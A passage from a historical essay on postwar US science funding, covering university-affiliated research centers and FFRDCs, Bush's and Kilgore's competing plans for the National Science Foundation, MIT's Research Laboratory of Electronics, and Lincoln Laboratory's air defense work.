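| Operator | A university or college | A university or a non-profit company |
| Education | Part of the mission | Not required |
| Competing for work | May usually bid for science and technology projects, with limits on development and production work | May not bid against private companies, apart from the exception for certain research programs at three laboratories |
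| Approving each task | The office that pays defines the task and justifies the choice of center; officials then check that it fits the center's mission | The primary sponsor approves all work before it goes on contract |
| Staff ceiling | None set by Congress | Congress limits the total across all ten defense centers |

Gallo lists the education requirement as one of the primary differences, but the 2010 plan does not include teaching among the characteristics that define a UARC. It requires only that the center be a research organization within a university or college. At APL, education has included scholarships and fellowships for staff, which the laboratory paid for from the Navy's fee.

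A UARC has greater freedom to compete, but its competitive work must not interfere with its defense work. If it makes its capabilities available to one company under a special exception, it must offer them equally to all potential industrial partners.

Official accounts differ on who approves a UARC's tasks. The Department of Defense says on its website that the primary sponsor approves all the work, as it does for an FFRDC. Gallo, relying on the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, describes looser supervision, in which the sponsor handles policy and contract oversight. The department's management plan is closer to Gallo's account. Under the plan, the primary sponsor helps set priorities but may not reject work from other defense organizations "without sufficient cause". An FFRDC's sponsor therefore has more control over the center's agenda, while a UARC can more easily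 build up a range of customers.

Only the Defense Department can create a UARC under these rules, and it normally has to choose the university through a competition. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, could sponsor a new FFRDC but would need some other legal arrangement to get a UARC.

### The laboratory today

APL's work now includes missile defense, submarines, spacecraft, cybersecurity and AI. Fleet defense is still prominent. In 2025, APL analysts sent more than 100 mission packages to Navy ships that use the Aegis missile defense system and reconstructed some engagements within hours, according to the laboratory's *2025 Annual Report*. David Van Wie, who has spent his whole career at APL, became its ninth director in July 2025.

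APL accounts for the $963 million figure at the top of Gallo's range for UARCs. *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for research and experimental development*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), puts the amount at $963.5 million in fiscal 2023, two thirds of the total for all 15 centers. NASA supplied 46 percent of APL's funding, so the Navy's laboratory depends heavily on a civilian agency. In fiscal 2024 APL's total rose to $1.29 billion, according to NCSES, and NASA's share fell to about a third because defense funding grew.

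These figures cover only federal commitments for research and development. Wikipedia's *Applied Physics Laboratory* gives a total budget of $2.09 billion and a staff of more than 8,800 as of 2025. Congress currently limits the ten defense FFRDCs to a combined 6,053 technical staff. APL's staff count includes nontechnical employees, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but a laboratory of this size would be hard to fit under that limit if it were still an FFRDC.

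## 1945–1950: who should pay for science after the war

Well before the war ended, both the leaders and the critics of the OSRD, a wartime agency, assumed that the government would keep paying for research, but they disagreed about who should control the money. Kilgore had been introducing bills on the subject since 1942. According to the historian Daniel Kevles in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science* (1995), Bush persuaded Roosevelt to ask for a report on postwar science policy partly to preempt Kilgore. Roosevelt died before the report was finished, so Bush submitted it to President Harry Truman in July 1945.

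### Bush's plan for one foundation

In *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945), Bush argued that the country was neglecting basic research, which seeks new knowledge without expecting an immediate practical result. Universities and a few research institutes did most of this work. Between 1930 and 1940, yearly research spending by industry and government rose from $140 million to $309 million, while spending at colleges and universities rose only from $20 million to $31 million. During the war, scientists had mostly applied what they already knew. The United States had also relied on Europe for many fundamental discoveries, and Europe was in ruins.

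Bush proposed a single new agency, the National Research Foundation, with divisions for medicine, natural sciences, national defense, scholarships, and publication. He wanted one agency because advances in one science often come from another, as when medicine draws on chemistry. He also wanted it to have no other duties, because an agency with operations to run is under constant pressure to show tangible results, and he thought that "research will always suffer when put in competition with operations".

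He laid down five principles for the foundation, which he called the Five Fundamentals:

1. Its funds should be stable enough to support programs lasting five years or longer.
2. Its leaders should be citizens who understand research and have an interest in promoting it.
3. It should work through contracts and grants to outside organizations and run no laboratories itself.
4. The universities and institutes it supports should keep control of their policies, staff and methods, and of the scope of their research.
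5. It should answer to the President and Congress.

The fourth principle gave scientists more freedom than the wartime contracts, under which the government chose the problem. For basic research in peacetime, Bush wanted scientists to work on "subjects of their own choice".

Under Bush's plan, the President would appoint nine unpaid members from outside government to run the foundation, and the members would choose its director. Bush asked Congress to relax the conflict-of-interest laws so that members could keep their regular jobs. A member still could not take pay from a profit-making company that received money from his own division, but a professor could serve even if the foundation was funding his university.

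Bush proposed that the Army and Navy improve existing weapons while the foundation's defense division paid civilian scientists for long-range military research. The division's committee would have five civilians and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. Congress would fund the division directly, and it could start projects without a request from the services. If Congress had created this division, university laboratories doing long-range military work could have had a civilian agency as their main customer.

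### Kilgore's alternative

Kilgore wanted elected officials to have more control over research and the public to share more directly in its results. He hoped to direct some research toward practical aims such as pollution control and cheap rural electricity. His 1942 bill would have let the government force patent owners to license inventions that were holding up war production. He softened his proposals over the next few years, and by 1946 his subcommittee had produced a compromise bill, S. 1850.

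The Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946) describes a foundation run by a single administrator, whom the President would appoint with the Senate's consent, and advised by a part-time board of experts. At least a quarter of the money would go to the states on an equitable geographic basis. The foundation could also support the social sciences. Bush had left them out of his plan and, according to Kevles, regarded them as little more than political propaganda.

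The two men also disagreed about patents. Kilgore thought taxpayers should not have to pay royalties to use the results of research they had already funded. Under S. 1850, inventions made entirely with federal funding would ordinarily be free for anyone to use. Bush wanted the government to have a free license for its own purposes, and would have let the foundation claim full ownership only in special cases.

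Bush objected that contractors could lose the rights to work they had paid for themselves, the same objection companies had raised to the NDRC's first patent clause. Bhaven Sampat's *Whose Drugs Are These?* describes how Kilgore gradually accommodated this objection. S. 1850 let a contractor keep some commercial rights if its own research had contributed substantially to an invention. Bush admitted during the war that there was no fully adequate way to handle such patents. His report largely avoided the problem by concentrating on basic research at universities, where patents seemed unimportant.

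Bush's plan and the Kilgore subcommittee's plan both relied mainly on existing institutions. The subcommittee thought a network of new government laboratories would probably work, but rejected the idea because it would take scientists and money away from universities.

### The veto and the 1950 act

In 1947 Congress passed S. 526, a bill much closer to Bush's plan. It gave the foundation's powers to 24 part-time members, who had to meet only once a year. They would elect nine members to an executive committee, which had to meet six times a year and would normally appoint the director. Truman vetoed the bill on 6 August.

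In his memorandum (Truman Library, 1947), Truman objected that the President could not hold the foundation's director responsible, because two layers of part-time boards would stand between them. He wrote that the foundation would be "divorced from control by the people". He also saw a conflict of interest, because most of the foundation's members would probably work for institutions eligible for its money. This would create suspicions of favoritism even if every member was honest. The OSRD had tolerated the same problem when Compton supervised the division that made his own university its largest contractor. Truman wanted such scientists to advise full-time officials, who would make the decisions.

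JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* quotes Bush's 1947 testimony to Congress that the foundation should be "fully responsible to the people", which for him meant responsible to Congress. But a board that met once a year would have been hard to supervise, so Truman's objection to part-time control seems sound even if one shares Bush's fear of political interference.

The argument took another three years to settle. On 10 May 1950 Truman signed the National Science Foundation Act and announced it from the rear platform of a train in Pocatello, Idaho, according to the National Science Foundation's *Important Historical Dates*. The act kept a part-time board of 24, but the President now appointed both the board and the director. Kilgore's geographic quota became an instruction to avoid "undue concentration" of funds, and on patents the act required only that the foundation protect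 the public interest. Sampat judges that the act was much closer to Bush's vision than to Kilgore's. That is fair for scientific autonomy and funding, but Truman prevailed on presidential appointment, the issue that had caused the veto.

The act required divisions for medicine, biology, the physical sciences with mathematics and engineering, and the training of scientists, but not for defense. Congress also capped the foundation's appropriation at $15 million a year until 1953. Bush had estimated that the foundation he had proposed would need $33.5 million in its first year and $122.5 million by its fifth.

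The foundation's first budget, in September 1950, was $225,000, enough to open an office. For fiscal 1952, the foundation asked for nearly the full $15 million and received $3.5 million (Mazuzan, *The National Science Foundation*, 1994). By then the country was fighting in Korea, and other agencies were already paying for most federally funded basic research.

### The agencies that filled the gap

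While Congress argued, several mission agencies, which fund research that serves their own work, took over parts of the role Bush had proposed for his foundation. The Navy quickly obtained legal authority for an Office of Naval Research (ONR) in 1946. A naval officer headed it, but a civilian chief scientist directed the research program. ONR's main purpose was to support research of direct use to the Navy, but it also paid for a great deal of unclassified basic research that had little to do with ships, including work by botanists, logicians and astronomers. It let scientists publish their results openly and asked eminent researchers to evaluate the projects.

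The Navy had practical reasons for its generosity. Research on the atomic nucleus had looked useless to the military in the 1930s but led to the atomic bomb, so nobody could be sure which other obscure subjects might matter. ONR also gave the Navy close ties with the universities, whose scientists it had depended on during the war.

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946, took over the bomb project's facilities in January 1947. Most of its research was for nuclear weapons, but it also paid for basic research and fellowships, mainly in physics. Congress had decided to keep nuclear knowledge under close government control, which made the commission the natural agency to fund the field.

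The commission eventually became interested in physics well beyond what it could use in weapons. In 1959 President Eisenhower backed a $100 million electron accelerator at Stanford. Such machines had no direct military use, but building them advanced high-speed electronics and data analysis. Kevles also describes them as insurance. If the physics produced something important for national security, the United States would have it before the Soviet Union.

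The Army and, from 1947, the independent Air Force paid for basic research too, usually in areas closer to military technology. The three services jointly supported MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, hoping to bring new physics into engineering faster. A later Defense Department directive described basic research as part of programs "committed to specific military aims".

Medical research went to the Public Health Service, whose National Institutes of Health took over many of the OSRD's medical contracts and built a popular program of grants to universities. The new National Science Foundation never activated its medical division because the institutes were already doing so much.

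The official series *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2006, Historical Tables* gives federal spending on research and development in these years. Its NASA figures for years before 1958 cover the agency's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics.

| Funder | Fiscal 1950, $ million | Fiscal 1954, $ million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Department of Defense, including ONR | 700 | 1,385 |
| Atomic energy and other national defense | 121 | 230 |
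| National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics | 43 | 48 |
| National Science Foundation | none | 4 |
| All others, including health and agriculture | 190 | 181 |
| Total | 1,054 | 1,848 |

The first two lines make up 78 percent of the total in 1950 and 87 percent in 1954. Kevles's figure of about 90 percent for the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission therefore fits the period after the Korean War began better than 1950. Most of the money went to developing equipment rather than basic research, so the Defense Department's $700 million cannot be compared directly with what Bush wanted for his foundation. The National Science Foundation accounted for about one dollar in 460 of the total in 1954.

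ONR's early record counts against Bush's claim that research always suffers inside an agency with operations to run. The Navy supported open-ended work for years and did it well enough that the National Science Foundation copied many of its techniques. The foundation's first director, Alan Waterman, had been ONR's chief scientist, and he recruited most of his senior staff from the Navy. But ONR worked under unusually good conditions. Military research budgets were growing, and the bomb and radar had just shown what physicists could do. A mission agency may be less willing to fund basic research when doing so means giving up something it needs next year.

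Nobody took over the coordinating role Bush had imagined for his foundation. The Bureau of the Budget wanted the National Science Foundation to evaluate other agencies' research programs, as the 1950 act directed. Waterman resisted, arguing that the law gave him too little authority and expecting larger, older agencies to resent the interference. He was probably right about the resentment, but his resistance left each agency to judge its own research.

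### Did military money change physics?

In his 1987 article *Behind Quantum Electronics*, the historian Paul Forman argued that military money had changed the direction of American physics. He believed the armed services were using physicists by drawing them toward techniques and devices with military value, although the physicists thought they were using the services to pay for work they wanted to do.

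Part of Forman's evidence is the scale of the funding. The historian David Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, cites his figures that the military provided 96 percent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. "Military" here presumably includes the Atomic Energy Commission, which was legally civilian but spent most of its research money on weapons.

Forman's other main evidence comes from quantum electronics, which uses the energy states of atoms and molecules to generate or control microwaves and light. The field produced the maser, a microwave forerunner of the laser, and better atomic clocks. The armed services were interested in both because they needed better radar, communications and navigation. The field took its name from a 1959 conference that the physicist Charles Townes organized at ONR's request.

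Kevles replied in *Cold war and hot physics* that physicists were active partners in this system. They advised the government on weapons, and from 1951 a Science Advisory Committee gave some of them access to the White House. High-energy particle physics, which had no obvious military use, flourished alongside quantum electronics, so physics did not become a branch of weapons engineering. In his 1995 essay, Kevles adds that the Defense Department listened to leading academics about what was worth studying and funded the researchers those academics considered most capable.

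The funding figures cannot settle this disagreement, because the 96 percent would be the same whether a physicist changed his research to please the Navy or the Navy paid for work he already planned to do. The growth of particle physics counts against any claim that the military left physicists no choice. But Kevles himself explains the government's spending on accelerators partly by prestige and competition with the Soviet Union, so physicists got the machines they wanted partly because the machines also suited the government's Cold War aims.

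Physicists' funding proposals would provide better evidence. If Forman is right, physicists with similar records should have had more success when they proposed work close to military needs, and some should have changed subject after their first grants. If Kevles is right, scientific reputation should predict funding much better than military relevance does. Even complete files would leave out the proposals that scientists never wrote because they expected a refusal. Historians could also compare American physics with physics in countries whose armed services paid for less of it. The United States itself offers almost no comparison group, because so few academic physicists there worked without military money.

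Kevles and Forman disagree less than they seem to, since Kevles mostly describes how much freedom individual physicists had, while Forman describes what the profession as a whole ended up studying. A physicist could choose freely among the projects on offer while agencies decided which fields would grow. Kevles himself concedes that making national security the main purpose of research funding was a political decision. There is good evidence that physicists had real choice over individual projects, but much weaker evidence that they had it over the balance between fields, where the government's priorities probably mattered more than most physicists liked to think.

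### Grants and long contracts

The National Science Foundation adopted the project grant, which leaves most decisions about the direction of research to scientists. A researcher wrote a proposal describing the intended work, methods, facilities, people and budget, and a university official had to sign it. A foundation program officer then sent the proposal to outside scientists for review, by mail or in a panel, and chose among the best. The grant went to the university to support that researcher's project. It covered the direct costs plus up to 15 percent for overhead.

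The foundation could favor some fields over others, but it depended on scientists to propose the work. ONR handled much of its university research similarly, although the Navy's interests set the broad limits.

An agency has more control over research when it funds a laboratory through a long contract. If the agency's needs change, the laboratory's managers can move people to a new problem without waiting for them to write a proposal.

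By 1950 the Navy was paying for science in two ways. Through the Office of Naval Research, it supported professors whose research might never have a naval use. Under a contract with Johns Hopkins, it also had several hundred people working on guided missiles at the Applied Physics Laboratory, which it could ask to find out why a missile had failed a test.

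## 1945–1960: MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics

MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics (RLE) fell somewhere between these two arrangements. The armed services paid for the whole laboratory under one contract, as the Navy did at APL, but professors and their students chose most of the problems.

MIT planned the laboratory well before the war ended. In their *Final Report* to the OSRD, Julius Stratton and Albert Hill (1946) write that MIT set aside money for it in 1943 and 1944. Stratton was RLE's first director and Hill his deputy. The physics and electrical engineering departments were to run the laboratory together, and any MIT staff member or student could use it for personal research in electronics. John Slater, the head of physics, expected it to have 60 to 75 people.

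### From the Radiation Laboratory to RLE

On 14 August 1945, the day Japan's surrender became public, DuBridge told the Radiation Laboratory's staff that it would close at the end of the year, according to MIT News' *An RLE timeline*. Soon afterwards the NDRC's radar division, acting on Truman's wishes, set aside money to continue the laboratory's basic research at roughly a peacetime rate until 30 June 1946, hoping that a permanent agency would then take over. DuBridge created a Basic Research Division for this work and had RLE administer it. When the rest of the Radiation Laboratory closed, the Basic Research Division continued from 1 January 1946 with OSRD money and RLE's managers already in charge. Most of these managers and their staff came from the wartime laboratory.

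RLE also took over surplus equipment worth about $1 million and space in Building 20, a temporary plywood building that the radar researchers had used. Sources differ on when RLE was founded. AIP's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Research Laboratory of Electronics records* gives 1 January, when MIT began administering the division for the NDRC, while MIT News reports that the division joined RLE on 1 July, when the NDRC's involvement ended.

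The armed services funded the laboratory because the National Science Foundation did not yet exist. Early in 1946 MIT began negotiating with the Army Signal Corps, the Army Air Forces and the Navy's Office of Research and Inventions, which became the Office of Naval Research later that year. They agreed on a contract in March, according to MIT News' *Lab's funding stemmed from postwar government contract* (1996). The three services split the funding equally, but only the Signal Corps signed, for simplicity. The contract continued the work at about the OSRD's rate of spending.

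This was the start of the Joint Services Electronics Program, which paid for university research of interest to all the services. Columbia, Harvard and the Polytechnic Institute of Brooklyn were also early members. Robb and Shostak write in *Proceedings of the Anniversary Symposium (40th) of the Joint Services Electronics Program* that Stanford, Berkeley and several others soon followed, and that 12 universities belonged in 1986.

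The program gave RLE $600,000 a year, and MIT added $50,000. That was more than twice the National Science Foundation's first budget four years later. The services' contribution was less than a thousandth of what the Defense Department spent on research and development in 1950.

In June 1946 RLE had about eighty people doing research and more than sixty in support, including machinists, glassblowers and technicians who made vacuum tubes. This was a small fraction of the Radiation Laboratory's wartime staff.

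### How the contract worked

A single contract covered the whole program. *An electronic correlator* (Cheatham) and *A Digital Electronic Correlator* (Singleton, 1950) describe different machines, but both credit the same Signal Corps contract and the same project number within it. RLE's managers could therefore start new work without negotiating a contract for each idea, and professors could share workshops that none of them could have justified alone.

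When the laboratory opened under the new contract, it had 17 faculty members from physics and electrical engineering. Many of the other researchers were graduate students who had worked on radar. MIT let people with wartime experience hold paid research posts while they studied for degrees. By the early 1960s, about 300 people had earned doctorates at RLE and 600 master's degrees. Most work under the contract was unclassified, and the services did not restrict publication.

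The services set up a technical advisory committee to oversee RLE, with one member from each service. John Keto and Harold Zahl came from the Air Forces' and Signal Corps' electronics laboratories, and Lieutenant Commander Emanuel Piore came from the Navy's research office. They met regularly with RLE's staff and managers to advise on the technical side of the contract. RLE's archive holds reports of the committee's meetings from 1955 to 1973, which would be the best place to look for cases in which the services pressed the laboratory to change its program.

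RLE could also give up work that no longer suited it. In March 1946 it passed its synchrotron, a particle accelerator, to MIT's new nuclear laboratory, which was better able to support the project. Several later projects were moved out in the same way once they needed a tighter focus or large equipment.

### Finding signals in noise

One of RLE's main subjects was communication theory, the mathematical study of how to send and recover information. Much of the inspiration came from Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had worked during the war on predicting the paths of aircraft from imperfect measurements. Wiener treated both messages and noise as random processes, describable only by their statistics. His former student Yuk-Wing Lee made this difficult theory usable for engineers.

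Jerome Wiesner, who joined the electrical engineering faculty in 1946 and later directed RLE, was part of the same circle. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes his recollection that "we were all fired up by Norbert Wiener's cybernetics", Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

The electronic correlator came out of this work. It could find a faint, regular signal hidden in random noise. The method is to multiply the voltage at each moment, f(t), by the voltage a fixed delay later, f(t + τ), and average the products over a long recording. Repeating this for many delays gives the autocorrelation function:

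φ(τ) = average of f(t) × f(t + τ)

Noise at one moment is almost unrelated to noise much later, so at long delays its products are positive about as often as negative and average out to nearly zero. A regular signal repeats, so its products do not cancel. If the signal is a sine wave of height A, φ(τ) settles into a wave of height A²/2 with the same period. The engineer can then find the signal's period and strength, but not its timing.

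The difficulty is the amount of arithmetic, because the leftover noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of products. For a sine wave one tenth as high as the typical noise voltage, it takes about 40,000 independent products to bring the leftover noise down to the level of the signal, and sixteen times as many to bring it down to a quarter of that level.

Thomas Cheatham, a doctoral student, built the first electronic analog correlator in 1948, and Henry Singleton followed with a digital one in 1949. *Application of Correlation Analysis to the Detection of Periodic Signals in Noise* (Lee, Cheatham and Wiesner, 1950) set out the theory and described a machine that calculated correlations.

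A technique for detecting weak signals in noise was useful for radar. In 1955 Wiener, John Barlow and Walter Rosenblith used it on recordings of brain waves, where a regular rhythm can be just as hard to see.

RLE's interest in communication also led it into linguistics. It formed a linguistics group in 1950 after a series of conferences on speech, and the group's work expanded from speech engineering to language in general, according to MIT News' *Research Laboratory of Electronics marks 50th anniversary*. Noam Chomsky joined in 1955 and shifted the emphasis to syntax. The Signal Corps probably would not have commissioned a theory of grammar, although the services had some interest in machine translation.

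### Zacharias's atomic clock

The physicist Jerrold Zacharias worked on how to keep time with atoms. Microwaves of one precise frequency, about 9.2 billion cycles a second, can move a cesium atom between two closely spaced energy states. This frequency is the same for every cesium atom, whereas pendulums and quartz crystals vary.

In a cesium clock, an oven sends a beam of atoms through a vacuum. A magnet bends their paths according to their energy state and lets only one state through. Those atoms then cross a field of microwaves from an electronic oscillator. If the oscillator has the right frequency, many of them change state, and a second magnet steers those that changed to a detector. A control circuit keeps adjusting the oscillator to hold the number of atoms reaching the detector at its peak. Counting the oscillator's cycles then gives the time.

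MIT News credits Zacharias, James Yates and R. D. Haun with the first practical atomic clock, in 1952. Other histories describe the cesium clock that Britain's National Physical Laboratory began running in 1955 in similar terms, so which came first depends on what counts as practical. The MIT project suited RLE because it combined atomic physics with the microwave electronics that its staff knew from radar.

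### What the services wanted from RLE

The military services hoped to stay in close contact with the latest electronics and to have a laboratory they could turn to for technical help in a crisis. Neither goal required them to choose each project.

MIT ran Project Meteor, a classified program to develop an air-to-air missile, under a separate contract with the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. RLE was responsible for the electronics. Guy Stever, a physicist who had worked at the Radiation Laboratory, became the program's executive officer after Stratton recruited him. He describes the program in *In War and Peace* (2002).

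Stever recalled being "hassled incessantly" by officers and civilian officials who came to check on the work. The Navy was paying for a missile and wanted to know when it would be ready, so at every budget cycle it asked for new programs, write-ups, cost estimates and schedules. By 1947 Stever had tired of managing the project and asked Stratton to let him become an ordinary professor. His memoir was written more than fifty years later, but it suggests that RLE's freedom came more from the terms of the joint contract than from any general military respect for professors.

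Meteor also influenced what professors worked on, though no one ordered them to change. The project offered to pay for equipment, supplies and research assistants for any faculty member whose work fitted its needs. Graduate enrollment was growing and students needed research projects, so professors responded quickly. Lan Jen Chu of RLE proposed a radar guidance component, and chemical engineers took up combustion in rockets and jet engines. MIT also used Meteor to persuade the Navy to pay for a supersonic wind tunnel, which later served many other programs.

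This supports part of the historian Stuart Leslie's sceptical account. In *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), Leslie calls his chapter on MIT "A University Polarized Around the Military". He argues that in many disciplines "the military set the paradigm for postwar American science" (quoted in *Science policy and the Cold War*, 2017). Like Forman, he is concerned with who decided which problems mattered.

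Much of RLE's early research carried over from the Radiation Laboratory, and its work on microwave tubes, waveguides (metal pipes that carry microwaves) and secure communications had clear military uses. But the military services did not keep RLE close to radar, whether or not they wanted to. The laboratory grew from five research groups in 1946 to thirty in 1961, and by then eighteen of the thirty belonged to a division for communication sciences and engineering that had developed from one of the original groups. Some of the research had moved into language and the nervous system.

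The armed services' larger demand was for the time of RLE's staff, who often spent their summers on defense studies. In 1950 Zacharias and Wiesner took part in Project Hartwell, a study of how to protect shipping. Their team worked on hiding a radio message in a signal that resembled noise. A receiver with a copy of the noise could recover the message by correlation, while an eavesdropper would hear only static. RLE's open research on signals and noise had become useful for secret communications within a few years.

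After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the start of the Korean War, the Pentagon asked RLE to double its budget and take on applied military projects. In 1951, after a study called Project Charles, MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory, which took over much of this work. Hill, who had succeeded Stratton as RLE's director, left in 1952 to run Lincoln.

RLE staff went too far when they wrote, in an anniversary account in MIT News, that RLE then "turned completely to unclassified civilian projects without direct military applications". Lincoln Laboratory paid for some of RLE's later research, graduate students moved between the two, and the Joint Services Electronics Program was still funding RLE in 1996.

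There is good evidence that RLE's members had technical independence. They could choose their methods, publish, and follow a question into a new field. The military services had more influence over where senior people spent their time than over these technical choices. Leslie is more convincing about MIT as a whole than about what individual RLE researchers could do.

### Why RLE is not an FFRDC

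RLE is still a large MIT laboratory, with 98 principal investigators and 513 graduate students in 2025. Its subjects now include quantum computing, atomic physics and biomedical engineering. The Defense Department supplies about a third of its sponsored research money, the National Institutes of Health a fifth, the National Science Foundation 15 percent and industry a tenth.

Because RLE has a mix of funders, no single agency can set its agenda as an FFRDC's sponsor can. RLE's professors compete for grants and can work with companies, and FFRDC rules would require them to give up much of this. According to AIP, MIT has had sole responsibility for the laboratory since July 1946.

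The armed services could ask RLE for advice, and for people in an emergency, but they could not expect its professors to spend years building one system on a military schedule. A continental air defense network needed that commitment, so MIT created a separate laboratory to work on it.

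## 1950–1958: Lincoln Laboratory and continental air defense

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about three years earlier than American intelligence expected. An Air Force aircraft collected radioactive dust, and a panel that Vannevar Bush convened confirmed on 19 September that it came from an atomic explosion. Soviet bombers could reach the United States over the Arctic, and the American radar network, which dated from the Second World War, had wide gaps.

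George Valley, a physicist at MIT, used his seat on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board to arrange a visit to a radar station. He found barely trained operators using wartime equipment. Their long-distance radios depended on the upper atmosphere, which a nuclear explosion would disturb. Valley wrote to the board's chairman with his concerns in November 1949, and by mid-December the Air Force had formed a committee of eight scientists under him. The committee met weekly from 20 January 1950.

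### The problem of low-flying bombers

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a radar on the ground cannot see an aircraft below its horizon. As a rough rule, an aircraft flying h feet above the ground comes into view at a distance of d miles, where

d ≈ 1.4 × √h

Radar can detect a bomber at 30,000 feet from about 240 miles away, but a bomber at 500 feet from only about 30. The area one radar can cover is proportional to the aircraft's altitude, so continuous coverage at 500 feet takes about sixty times as many radars as at 30,000. The committee calculated that a bomber attacking an American city would need to fly low for only a tenth of its journey, which would reduce its range only slightly.

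The only remedy in 1950 was to place many radars close together, but someone then had to combine all their reports during the raid. Valley's committee wanted the radars to send their data to a central computer, which would work out where each aircraft was going and direct fighters to it. According to SIGCIS, a group of computing historians, the committee's declassified report treated converting radar signals into digital form as a bigger obstacle than the computing.

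Two groups near Valley's office were already working on these problems. At the Air Force's Cambridge Research Laboratory, John Harrington had built an early modem that turned radar signals into digital code and sent them over telephone lines. At MIT, Jay Forrester was building Whirlwind, a computer meant to respond to events in real time. It had begun as a flight simulator for the Navy, which was about to stop paying for it. Computer manufacturers had dismissed Valley as a crackpot when he asked them for such a machine, and he learned about Whirlwind only when he ran into Jerome Wiesner of RLE, who told him about it.

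In September 1950 the two groups tested the idea at Hanscom Field, an airfield outside Boston. An aircraft flew past an experimental radar that the Radiation Laboratory had built during the war. Harrington's device sent the radar's signal to Whirlwind by telephone line, and the result appeared on the computer's screen.

### Why the Air Force wanted MIT

Louis Ridenour, the Air Force's chief scientist, proposed a laboratory for air defense that November. He thought it would need about 100 people and $2 million a year. On 15 December he and Valley, himself an MIT professor, drafted the Air Force's letter of request to James Killian, MIT's president. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, signed it the same afternoon. The letter cited MIT's experience of running the Radiation Laboratory, its professors' work on Valley's committee and its closeness to the Cambridge Research Laboratory.

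Killian had serious reservations about the new laboratory because MIT had already put so much effort into the Radiation Laboratory and other war projects. Ridenour told him it would stimulate the electronics industry in whichever state it was built. Killian asked to study the need for a laboratory first, and the Air Force agreed. The study, Project Charles, ran from February to August 1951 with support from all three services. F. Wheeler Loomis, a physicist from the University of Illinois, directed 28 scientists, 11 of them from MIT.

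The members of Project Charles endorsed Valley's plan for a centralized system built around a digital computer, and a laboratory to develop it. According to McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958*, a history for the Air Defense Command, Loomis cautioned that the group knew of no new invention "comparable with radar" that would solve the problem simply. But the study was a weak check on Valley's ideas. Valley chaired its panel on aircraft warning and control, MIT had begun experiments before the study was complete, and most of the members later joined the laboratory they had recommended, with Loomis as its first director.

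Killian also insisted on a separate site because he believed that secret research on campus was incompatible with MIT's duty to share its results. The Air Force built the laboratory at Hanscom Field, where the towns of Bedford, Lexington and Lincoln meet. Other military projects had already used the names Bedford and Lexington, so this one became Project Lincoln and then Lincoln Laboratory. MIT kept the laboratory even after the campus protests of 1969.

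Loomis copied the Radiation Laboratory's structure, with a steering committee, divisions that each developed a system, and groups that each designed a component. Lincoln Laboratory had more than 300 employees by September 1951 and 1,800 two years later, eighteen times Ridenour's estimate.

These dates rule out the common claim, repeated by Gallo, that Lincoln was founded during the Second World War. Even the Radiation Laboratory had been closed for almost five years when Ridenour made his proposal. Some accounts give the year 1952, which matches the completion of Lincoln's first building.

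### Whirlwind and the Cape Cod trial

Lincoln first built a small version of the system in eastern Massachusetts, with radars around Cape Cod and Whirlwind in Cambridge. It worked as follows:

1. Each radar site turned its echoes into digital messages and sent them over a leased telephone line.
2. Whirlwind held the messages in a temporary store, because the radars were not synchronized and their reports arrived at irregular times.
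3. Filters removed false echoes from hills and other clutter.
4. The computer placed the remaining reports on a common map. It predicted where each known aircraft would appear next and matched new reports to the predictions, so that several radars watching one aircraft produced a single track.
5. Operators decided whether each aircraft was hostile. To select one, they pointed a light-sensing gun at its symbol on the screen.
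6. An operator assigned a fighter, and the computer calculated its course and kept correcting it as the target moved.

Whirlwind was at first too unreliable for this because its memory used special vacuum tubes that failed about every two hours. In August 1953 Forrester's group began replacing them with grids of tiny magnetic rings, each storing one binary digit in the direction of its magnetization. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the computer's speed doubled, the average time between memory failures rose to two weeks, and memory maintenance fell from four hours a day to two hours a week.

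The Cape Cod system was working by September 1953. It could track 48 aircraft and direct 10 fighters at once. It used data from three radars at the end of that year and from 13 by 1955.

The Air Force tested the system by sending its own bombers on mock attacks against Boston. In the first formal series, between November 1955 and January 1956, 62 fighters went up against 50 bombers, and 24 of the fighters made successful interceptions. After the final series in 1957, Lincoln reported a success rate of almost 100 percent as long as the number of interceptions stayed within the system's capacity, which an enemy would have had good reason to exceed.

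### The 1952 Summer Study

Without early warning, fighters would have little time to take off and little space to stop a raid. In the summer of 1952, Jerrold Zacharias, who had been associate director of Project Charles, led a study of this problem at Lincoln. The members included Albert Hill, by then Lincoln's director, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. They estimated that existing and planned defenses would destroy at most 20 percent of attacking bombers, and that a concentrated effort could raise this to between 60 and 70 percent. They recommended a line of radars across the far north, from Alaska to Greenland, to give three to six hours' warning.

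The Air Force had paid for the study but did not like the result. Its leaders thought the best protection was a bomber force strong enough to deter an attack, and they feared that air defense would take billions of dollars from the bombers. Vandenberg told Congress in March 1953 that a defense able to stop 25 percent of attackers was already highly capable. An officer quoted in TIME's *Maginot Line of the Air* said of air defense, "There isn't any line you can hold in the air."

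The Air Force declined to recommend the report to the National Security Council, which advised the president. According to Holbrow's *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* (2006), Lloyd Berkner, a radio physicist who supported the Arctic line, instead took the group's ideas to the State Department and the National Security Resources Board. The board's chairman put the report before the council. One Air Force general complained that the service might have to spend "billions on defense gadgetry" at the expense of its bombers.

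McMullen writes that the council took no concrete action in response, while Holbrow reports that Truman signed a directive on 31 December 1952 to build prototype stations. Dwight Eisenhower's administration made the main decisions. One committee advised against a crash program. A second, led by a general close to Eisenhower, accepted most of the Summer Study's recommendations in July 1953, and the Soviet test of a thermonuclear weapon in August weakened the remaining opposition. In October the council approved air defense improvements that it expected to cost $20 billion over five years. Eisenhower approved the Arctic line, called the Distant Early Warning Line, in February 1954, and it began operating in 1957.

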